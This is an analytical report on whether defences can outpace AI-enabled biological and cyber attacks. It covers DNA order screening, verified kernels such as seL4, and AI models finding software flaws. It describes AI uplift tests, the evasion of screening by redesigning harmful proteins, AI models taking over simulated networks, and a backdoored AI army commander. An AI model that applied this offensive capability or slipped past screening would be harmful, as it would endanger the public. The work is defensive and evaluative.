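An attack on crops or livestock can cause a famine without infecting anybody. Shulman's first premise is that a pathogen needs a physical route into the body, and respirators can block that route in people but not in wheat or cattle. His sealed greenhouses would protect crops, but they would be very expensive. If each of 340 million Americans needed 2,000 square feet of greenhouse at $50 per square foot, a twentieth of the price assumed for sealed housing, the greenhouses would cost $34 trillion, as much as the housing. No present-day economy could afford both, though AI-enabled industry might be able to.

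Defenders have some advantages against attacks on farming. Scientists and farmers stay healthy, a country can live on stored grain for a time, and farmers can plant other crops if a disease hits one. These advantages give defenders time to develop a treatment or a resistant variety, but they do not block the attack in Shulman's sense. They would help least where people have little stored food and depend on one staple.

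Contaminated food and water are easier to deal with because people can kill the organism by boiling or cooking before they swallow it. If the illness does not then spread from person to person, it harms only those who ate or drank the contaminated supply. Contagious diseases that spread by touch or body fluids are harder. Esvelt worries that a worker might take off a contaminated respirator, touch the outside and then rub an eye, and he says some healthcare workers would need extra protection from diseases like Ebola.

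Some engineered genetic changes could spread through wild species. Esvelt invented one kind, the CRISPR-based gene drive, which passes an altered gene through a whole wild population and might help eradicate malaria. He says individual researchers could now, in principle, use such tools to alter ecosystems. A gene drive spreads only as fast as the species breeds, so defenders would have longer to respond than in a human epidemic. He proposes extending monitoring from sewage to rivers and other waterways to detect gene drives.

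The most extreme threat of this kind is mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same set of forms. A mirror organism would use the opposite set. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the enzymes that break down living matter might not fit a mirror bacterium, so it could multiply without control and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against creating such organisms, and an accompanying report concluded that mirror bacteria "could plausibly be created in the next one to few decades". Amodei acknowledges substantial uncertainty about whether anyone could make them and what they would do.

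Mirror bacteria would defeat much of the plan described earlier. A sealed building could still keep them out, because filters sort particles by size, not handedness. But the bacteria might persist indefinitely in soil and water, which even a good medicine would not clean, and might ruin the plants and animals that people eat. Sequencing might also need new chemistry, because the natural enzymes that laboratories use to prepare samples might not work on mirror DNA.

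The best protection against mirror bacteria is that nobody has made one. Rob Wiblin suggested in a 2026 interview that AI assistance would make the difference only for a state programme, because no one else would be close enough to succeeding. Amodei worries that AI far more capable than today's could discover how to make one much sooner. If he is right, the technology that would generate the money for shelters and greenhouses would also bring this threat closer.

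### Whether AI would create more attackers

The number of attempts each year depends on how many people could make a pandemic agent and how many of them would want to. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest published protocols for assembling a virus, though he added that no one had yet identified a virus likely to start a new pandemic. Nobody knows what share of capable people would make an attempt, but to illustrate the effect of their number, suppose one in a million does each year. With 30,000 capable people, there would be an attempt about once in 33 years. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people, there would be 30 attempts a year. Keeping the yearly risk of catastrophe within 1 per cent would then require each attempt to have no more than about a one in 3,000 chance of success.

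Amodei thinks the share of capable people who want to attack could rise as well. Today someone with the skill to release a plague usually has a career and a lot to lose, so skill and murderous intent rarely occur together. He fears that AI would give the skill to disturbed people who lack the discipline to acquire it themselves. The best objection, in his view, is that such people may not choose biology even if they can, since an attack takes months of patience, cannot easily single out victims and may infect the attacker. He calls this "very flimsy protection". Respirators would weaken it slightly, because attackers could wear them to reduce their own risk of infection.

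The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

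The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further through almost every stage, even when its members did not finish. However, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

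Whether better chatbots would change the result depends on why the novices failed. They might help only a little if the novices lacked manual skill, but could remove the obstacle if the chatbot misled them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' conversations. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

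Developers rate those newer models as more dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the next threshold, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic also treated a less powerful model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having reached the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic based these judgements of its own models largely on tests and expert opinion, and no published trial has repeated the Hong experiment with a 2026 model.

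Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give relevant attackers significant help, so a model below the new threshold might have met the old one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the judgement depends on tests that require a lot of expert labour, and that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May.

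Richard Moulange, a policy researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, thinks the debate has paid too much attention to novices. He told Wiblin in January 2026, before Hong and colleagues published their trial, that researchers had not really found large gains from AI among novices but were finding them among skilled people such as PhD students. Novices may fail even with good advice, while the most capable groups need little help. People in between know enough to ask the right questions and notice a bad answer. He cited the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about what went wrong in an experiment. Expert virologists scored 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and the best AI system of early 2025 scored about 45 per cent.

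A little evidence from actual use supports this. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, all involving scientists. Perhaps none of them wanted a weapon, since much of this research also has peaceful uses. If Moulange is right, AI will add fewer attackers than the 30 million in the example, but those it adds will be more likely to succeed. AI could also help states. Esvelt considers pandemic weapons useless to powerful states because pandemics spread indiscriminately, but a state that had lost its nuclear deterrent might find them useful.

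### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Society can also reduce the number of serious attempts by making the materials harder to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen. Companies that sell it can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and refuse suspicious orders. This screening works whichever AI model the customer used, which matters because safeguards on the models are patchy. One survey cited in the report found that only 3 per cent of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards.

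Esvelt estimated that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorised access more than 100-fold. In the earlier example, that would cut 30 attempts a year to fewer than one every three years. Actual screening has been much less complete. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. If even a few suppliers do not screen properly, a determined attacker can look for one of them, so screening by the last few suppliers to adopt it may reduce the risk more than screening by the first hundred.

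AI can also disguise what a sequence does. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available software to change the sequences of harmful proteins while trying to preserve their function. Screening tools missed thousands of the redesigned versions. The team then worked with the tools' makers to improve them, after which they caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The study covered individual proteins such as toxins, which do not spread from person to person, so it is only indirect evidence about pandemic viruses.

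Whether a 3 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal. If suppliers only decline suspicious orders, and each order has an independent 3 per cent chance of passing, someone who places 50 orders has a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If suppliers report the first refusal and the police act on it, the chance stays near 3 per cent. Sharing records between suppliers may therefore help as much as a better screening algorithm.

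Two gaps would remain. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, can bypass the suppliers' checks. The second gap is that a database lists only known dangers. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, a scientist said that predicting harmful proteins that do not yet exist is a significant future challenge.

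Amodei complained that American law did not require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. That may no longer be true. Homeland Security Newswire listed a report in *Science* in November 2026 that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which experts gave "tempered praise". RAND recommends screening as one of several layers of defence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists the others as restricted access to AI models, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

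### Whether the attacker keeps the advantage

Amodei believes attackers have the advantage in biology. Pathogens "spread rapidly on their own", he writes, while defenders must quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people. He supports work on air disinfection, protective equipment and faster vaccines, but he expects only limited help from them and would rely mainly on preventing attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says better biosecurity can probably reduce biological risks at least partly, through measures such as cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Its chapter on these risks does not judge whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

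The asymmetry Amodei describes applies most to defences that have to be organised after an attack begins. A germicidal lamp already installed in the ceiling needs no organising at that point, and a respirator already in a cupboard needs very little. Amodei allows that future technology could shift the balance towards defence, so he and Shulman may disagree mainly about how much to rely on defences that few people have installed so far, and less about what the balance could eventually be.

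| Shulman's premise | Respiratory pandemics | Other biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers and sterilisation work on any organism | Sound in principle, but homes, poor fit and refusal leave gaps | Works for water and cooked food, fails for open fields and wildlife |
| Sequencing can detect unknown organisms | Good for slow diseases, too insensitive today for fast ones | Needs sampling of farms and waterways, and perhaps new methods for mirror life |
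| Neither technology helps attackers much | Mostly true, though masks make an attack safer for the attacker | Mostly true |
| Defenders can install both in advance | True of masks, lamps and filters | True only of routes that defenders have thought of |
| Costs fall and wealth grows | Masks are affordable now | Sealed farming would need a far larger economy |

For respiratory pandemics, the case for blocking is good wherever a government has prepared, and its main weaknesses are practical ones that trials and stockpiles could reduce. But nothing comparable to a respirator protects a continent's crops or soil, so against those threats, defenders still depend on stopping people from making the organism.

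## Building computer systems that cannot practically be broken into

Defenders of computer systems, unlike doctors, can redesign what is under attack. A respirator keeps a virus away from the lungs but leaves them no less vulnerable, whereas a power company can replace any part of the software in its control room. The hope is that cheap AI labour could remove a program's flaws or prove that there are none. This assumes that suitable methods already exist and are rarely used mainly because they take so much skilled labour.

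### How to remove whole classes of flaw

Many dangerous flaws involve memory. A program in an older language such as C can write past the end of the space it reserved for some data (a buffer), or keep using that space after releasing it. An attacker who controls what the program writes there can sometimes make it run the attacker's own instructions. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers in 2011 made a digital song that played normally on a PC but overflowed a buffer in a car's CD player, letting them run their own code.

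Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Rust's compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Other checks stop the running program if it tries to read or write outside its allotted memory. But programmers can still make other kinds of mistakes, such as letting any customer see any account.

Dividing a system into isolated components limits what an attacker can gain from the flaws that remain. Designers give each component only the access it needs, so someone who takes over a drone's camera software cannot reach the motors. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these divisions with help from the hardware. A unit in the processor checks every memory address a component uses against a table that only the kernel can change. A similar unit can restrict devices such as cameras,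 which might otherwise write to memory unchecked. One flaw in the kernel can undo these protections, so the kernel is the most important part to get right.

Testing cannot show that a kernel has no flaws. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second it would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. Formal verification covers every input at once, much as algebra proves a formula for all numbers. The programmers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program may do. If S is the set of behaviours the specification allows and C is the set of behaviours the program can have, they prove that

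C ⊆ S.

The program then obeys any rule that every behaviour in S obeys, such as "no component alters another's data without permission". A computer checks each step of the proof.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that leaves as much as it can to separate components, including the software for cameras and other devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* how they proved it correct at NICTA, an Australian research institute. They wrote a specification and a working prototype, then rewrote the prototype by hand in C to make it fast. In 2009 they finished proving that the prototype does only what the specification allows, and that the C code does only what the prototype allows. Later work extended the proof to the machine code that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler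 could not undermine it.

They could then prove security properties about the specification, which is much simpler than the code. Proving integrity, the rule that no component can change data without permission, took about seven months of one person's labour. Proving confidentiality, the rule that no component can obtain another's secrets, took over three years of labour, because a program can meet its specification and still leak. For instance, if the specification allows a program to return either of two results, which one it returns could depend on a secret. The team had to remove such open choices from the specification and update the earlier proofs.

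The seL4 kernel has roughly 10,000 lines of code. It took 2.2 person-years to design and write and 20.5 to prove correct, though nine of those 20.5 went into general tools that other projects could reuse. The first proof had 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4. By 2014 the proofs and specifications totalled 480,000 lines. Klein and colleagues put the cost at $362 per line of code, and estimated that a similar new kernel would cost $127 per line.

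Students and other developers had found 16 defects in the C code through ordinary use before work on the proof began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Changing the code can take a lot of work, because the team has to repair the proof each time. One simple new function took a day to design and write, and up to a week to verify. A set of larger features took several months to build and one and a half to two person-years to verify.

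The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a violation of the specification in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of code or assumption that the proofs did not cover, including the code that starts the machine. Although this is the project's own account, the pattern is good evidence that proofs prevent flaws in the code they cover.

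### An attack on a flying helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested these methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the vehicles, and gave them the source code and six weeks with each version. At the start they took control of a small quadcopter in flight. In 2013 they also compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

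The HACMS researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a memory-safe language and proved that it would ignore any message without valid credentials. The red team failed to break in. For the next test, the researchers used seL4 to separate the essential flight software from an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera, and gave the red team full control of the Linux system. During a flight, the red team destroyed the camera application but could not affect how the quadcopter flew.

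The final tests simulated an attack by a maintenance worker and another through a camera that came with malware installed. In February 2017 the helicopter flew its course under both attacks, and the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that hackers at the DEF CON conference could not break into the quadcopter either. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's designers, dated that test to 6 August 2021.

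Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, and they did not have to replace all its software. They first moved the old system, unchanged, into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on seL4. This let them split the system into separate parts that could communicate only in limited ways, though the move added no security by itself. They then rewrote the most important parts and left the camera software as it was. If this works for power stations and water plants, defenders can secure old systems without starting again.

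The tests excluded attacks that required physical access to the vehicle (apart from the simulated insider), and they assumed that the hardware was correct. A few failed attacks by human teams are far too little evidence for a leak rate of one in 100 million, so confidence at that level has to come from the proofs.

### Whether AI could supply the labour

Fisher and colleagues, who managed HACMS at DARPA, wrote in 2017 that nobody could yet verify all software fully and that it seemed unlikely anyone ever would. They cited a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. If a new kernel of 8,700 lines takes eight person-years to write and prove, a system of 50 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years at the same rate, which is more than nine years of work for all 5,000 experts. At $127 per line, it would cost about $6.4 billion. A rich country could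 afford that today, so the shortage of experts is the bigger obstacle.

That calculation assumes the cost per line stays the same as programs grow, which may be optimistic. In 2017 the most thorough proof methods worked on programs of up to about 100,000 lines. But some programs are easier to verify than a kernel. A compiler's correct behaviour is simple to state, since its output must do what its input describes, and one person could have verified the CompCert compiler in three years.

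| Verified system | Code and proof | Labour | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 490,000 lines | 13 person-years, without general tools | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified rival |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines | 3 person-years | Its programs run 7–12% slower than those from a standard compiler with moderate optimisation |
| CertiKOS hypervisor, which runs virtual machines | 20,500 lines | 1 person-year | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
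| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines | 6 person-months | 24% slower on ten popular websites |

Writing proofs should suit AI well, because a computer can check the result. The checker rejects bad proofs, so an AI system's mistakes waste time but do not make the program less safe. If a system proved a given step in one attempt out of five, and its attempts were independent, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, and the system might never prove some steps. Automatic checking also helps developers to train AI. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) makes this point about finding flaws in code, and it applies at least as well to proofs.

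Withers also doubts that defenders can afford to use the best AI on everything they own. The most capable systems take a lot of computing power to run, and an attacker can concentrate on one part. This is a serious problem for defences that must watch a network all the time, but less so for proofs, because one proof protects every copy of a program. A company that writes its own software would still have to pay for its own proofs.

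Some evidence already suggests that AI can make memory-safe rewriting cheap. Bun is a popular program for running and building JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to move its 535,496 lines of code from Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, to Rust. The rewrite took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model he used, so his account is not independent. However, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool.

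Before the full translation, Sumner worked out with the model how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three files. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated each piece of code, and at least two others, which could not see the first copy's reasoning, checked the translation for errors. They continued until the translated program passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, on six combinations of operating system and processor.

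The translation passed every test, but users and developers later found 19 new faults, most of them caused by code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so part of the program stopped working for some users. Sumner says his team has fixed all 19 and that the new version also corrects 128 faults from the old one.

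Another of these faults came from a mistake in the old code that could make it write just past the end of a list. The AI copied the mistake into Rust, but when a large project triggered it, the Rust program stopped instead of writing past the end. An attacker might still use such a mistake to crash the program, but would find it much harder to take control.

The rewrite left other risks in place. About 4 per cent of the Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler does not enforce all its rules. Bun also still relies on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine and its encryption library, and a faithful translation keeps any logic errors in the original code. Since the rewrite, an automated tool has run Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion times with varied inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

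No one has proved that the new Bun meets a specification. That would be much harder, and a new verified kernel is estimated to cost about 400 times as much per line as Bun did. Memory-safe rewriting may therefore become common well before proof does. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison, concluded from Bun that programmers are no longer locked in to the language they started with. If he is right, many owners of old software could soon afford to remove its memory flaws.

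### Where proofs stop

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification itself can be wrong. If the specification for a bank's software does not require customers to have enough money for a transfer, a verified program may let them spend money they do not have. Writing a proof helps to find such errors. When the seL4 team linked its specification to the prototype, it had to make about 500 changes to the two, about half of which corrected mistakes in the design. Programmers can also prove that a long specification obeys short rules, which leaves much less for people to check by eye. They still have to think of the right rules, and an AI system that writes both the specification and the proof could make its task easier by choosing weak rules.

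Attackers can also learn secrets from how a computer behaves, such as how long it takes to answer. Suppose a lock takes slightly longer to reject an eight-digit code for each correct digit. An attacker can then find the code in at most 80 guesses instead of 100 million. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proof of confidentiality does not cover such timing channels. As presented in NICTA (2013), that proof also applied only if devices could not access memory directly. Programmers can reduce timing leaks by writing code that always takes the same time, and owners can keep their most important keys on a separate machine, but these precautions provide less assurance than a proof.

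Compilers and chips can also have flaws. In 2011, the researcher John Regehr and his team reported 325 bugs that they had found in C compilers by giving them random programs. The few in CompCert were all in its unverified parts or its description of the hardware, and its developers later fixed and verified the faulty part of the compiler. The seL4 project argues that its remaining assumptions reflect a limited budget, and that researchers could in theory remove them all. Engineers can also verify a chip's design, but this does not show that the factory built the chip as designed. A country with AI-enabled industry could reduce that risk, though not remove it, by making its own chips and inspecting samples.

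Even software that has been proven correct cannot distinguish its owner from a thief who has the owner's password. The HACMS quadcopter ignored messages without valid credentials, but it would have obeyed someone who had stolen them. The best defence is to limit what any one set of credentials can do. The later HACMS vehicles had a verified geofence, a program that kept them inside a set area whatever other commands they received. A power company could similarly require two people to approve any command that might damage a generator.

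Insiders can do great harm with little skill, as Lohn notes, because they already have access. HACMS showed that isolation can contain both a maintenance worker with malicious software and a component that a supplier has corrupted. A programmer who can change the kernel is more dangerous, but the seL4 team's computers recheck the proofs after every change, which would expose a hidden flaw that breaks the specification. The programmer would have to alter the specification or the proof checker instead. Both are easier to guard than millions of lines of code, and an owner could require several people to approve any change to them.

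AI components are the hardest case because nobody can fully specify good judgement. Engineers can treat an AI system like the helicopter's camera, isolating it and using a small verified program to block dangerous outputs. This works well when the limit is simple, such as a boundary on a map. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that its method becomes less useful when security depends on the behaviour of large trusted components. An AI system commanding an automated army is such a component. It must be able to order attacks, and no simple rule separates a lawful order from a treacherous one. Verified software could keep outsiders from seizing the army, but it could not rule out the hidden code word Shulman worries about, because the supplier would have trained it into the AI system itself.

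### How much security would be enough

Cyberattacks so far have done much less harm than the computer claim is meant to rule out. According to Withers, credible estimates put the global damage from cybercrime at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity, and NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage. Withers adds that cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated ones take months to plan. AI could remove that limit, so future attacks may be more dangerous than past ones suggest.

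Hardening the systems whose failure could kill millions of people, and making sure everything else can recover quickly, is more realistic than securing every computer. The systems to harden include power, water, payment systems, laboratories that handle dangerous organisms or make DNA, weapons, and the data centres that run the most capable AI. If these systems used 1,000 kinds of controller, each with 100,000 lines of critical software, writing and proving all of it at $127 per line would cost $12.7 billion, not much more than the damage from NotPetya. Installing it would cost extra. Lohn points out that critical infrastructure is hard to defend because it is so varied and has so many parts. In the United States, much of it belongs to local authorities with small budgets.

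Quick recovery makes it less important to prevent every break-in. If engineers can restore a region's electricity within a day, an attacker who succeeds every month causes at most 12 days without power a year. If the attack destroys equipment that takes a year to replace, one success could be catastrophic. Operators therefore need clean copies of their software that an attacker cannot reach, and spare parts for machines that take a long time to build. Simple mechanical limits, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high, can prevent some physical damage even if an attacker controls every computer in the plant.

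If the same verified kernel were used everywhere, the proof would protect every copy, but a flaw in the chip beneath it could expose them all at once. Using two independent designs would reduce this risk, if each could keep essential services running without the other. This would be expensive for ordinary offices but reasonable for a power grid.

Weapons and AI data centres need the strictest protection, because their owners may not be able to regain control of them after an attack. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but a government that has lost control of an automated army may not be able to reach the machines it needs to repair.

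## What AI has done so far for cyber attackers and defenders

In 2025 and 2026, companies and volunteers defending software mainly used AI models to search existing code for flaws, then repaired those flaws one at a time. This is less ambitious than proving software correct. Attackers can search the same code with similar models. Who benefits depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly defenders can write and install repairs.

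### Searching existing code

The first large public test was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a later analysis, calls it the largest competition to date for fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws. For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of real software. DARPA reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (77 per cent) and repaired 43 (61 per cent), taking 45 minutes on average. The figures for the semifinal a year earlier were 37 and 25 per cent, according to the AIxCC organisers' presentation. These are combined totals, so a defender who used only one system would probably have found fewer.

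The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. Six is a small sample, but a real weakness in repairing C code would matter because much of the software in operating systems and industrial equipment is written in C.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave early access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. OpenAI has a similar programme for vetted defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs,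 400 of them that serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These totals come from Anthropic itself, and outsiders cannot check most of them until users have installed the fixes and Anthropic publishes the details.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published much more about its results. Its engineers had tried AI models on their code for several years, but the early ones only read the code and raised too many false alarms. The newer system has a model look for a flaw in one part of the browser and build a test that triggers it. If the test doesn't work, the engineers never have to see the claim. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes an early round in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports in two weeks. With the later model, Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 security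 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 180 of the 271 security flaws were high severity, 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One flaw had been in the code for 20 years.

Not every one of the 271 flaws would have let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla rates a flaw as high-severity based on symptoms such as a certain type of crash, without checking whether anyone could build an attack on it. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Some of those layers stopped the AI. A few years earlier, Mozilla had closed off one route by changing the browser's design instead of repairing each flaw along it. Mozilla's logs show that the AI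 tried that route many times and failed.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, describes a much less dramatic experience in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Curl transfers data between computers, and more than 20 billion copies of it run on phones, cars, televisions and servers. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan the project's 178,000 lines of code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws, but Stenberg's team decided that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, leaving one low-severity flaw. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over the model had been "primarily marketing".

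Flaws in curl were unusually hard to find because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, which had removed the easier ones. Stenberg himself says that AI tools in general are much better at finding flaws than older code analysers. His result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was not much better than the other AI tools at finding flaws in curl, but poor evidence about programs that nobody has searched with such tools.

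In September an Anthropic employee using the company's newer scanner found another flaw in curl, one of the worst in a long time. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. The project has confirmed at least 81 vulnerabilities during 2026, compared with the 188 it had published in its whole history up to May. Writing curl in a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81, although the serious flaw found in September was a memory error.

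### The backlog between finding and fixing

Anthropic's May update also reported that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model estimated that 6,202 of these were of high or critical severity. Security researchers, mostly from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 (91 per cent) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62 per cent) as high or critical. If the same share holds for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the projects, and they had fixed 75.

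On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for flaws of every severity on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms. Anthropic also said in May that it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had released without announcing them.

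Between the May update and the November count, the outside firms reviewed fewer than 30 flaws a day. At that rate, they would need about three years to review the remaining 31,590, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the rate of disclosure.

Fixing the flaws that models report is slow. Someone first has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether anyone has already reported it and write to the maintainers. The maintainers then have to design a repair that does not break anything else, test it and release it. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to fix, and that some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly.

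Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its team could rest. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, hoping that more outsiders will help fix them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but he sees no alternative.

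Companies that own their code and pay their engineers can move faster. Mozilla needed code from more than 100 people to handle its many flaws, and it had enough people to write it. Anthropic reports that companies used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software.

AI may eventually ease the labour shortage it has created. The systems in DARPA's final repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. Stenberg says AI tools can often suggest a fix for curl, though usually not a complete one. If models' repairs become good enough for maintainers to accept after a brief check, the backlog could shrink quickly. Until then, better searching mainly adds to the list of known but unfixed flaws, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same ones.

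### Simulated and real attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what models can do for an attacker. Its main test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

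AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that test before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network test in three of ten attempts.

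AISI also has a larger set of short tasks that each test one skill. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the set can no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

Neither simulated network had security staff or monitoring software trying to stop the model, and it faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

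A few researchers have run such tests. Of 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, ten took place on a simulated company network and ten on a simulated military network. The attackers broke into at least two machines in every contest on the company network, while every contest on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held whichever AI model was defending, which suggests that the network's design mattered more than the defender's skill. Two simulated networks are too few to generalise from, but the result is consistent with the case for redesigning systems rather than just monitoring them more closely.

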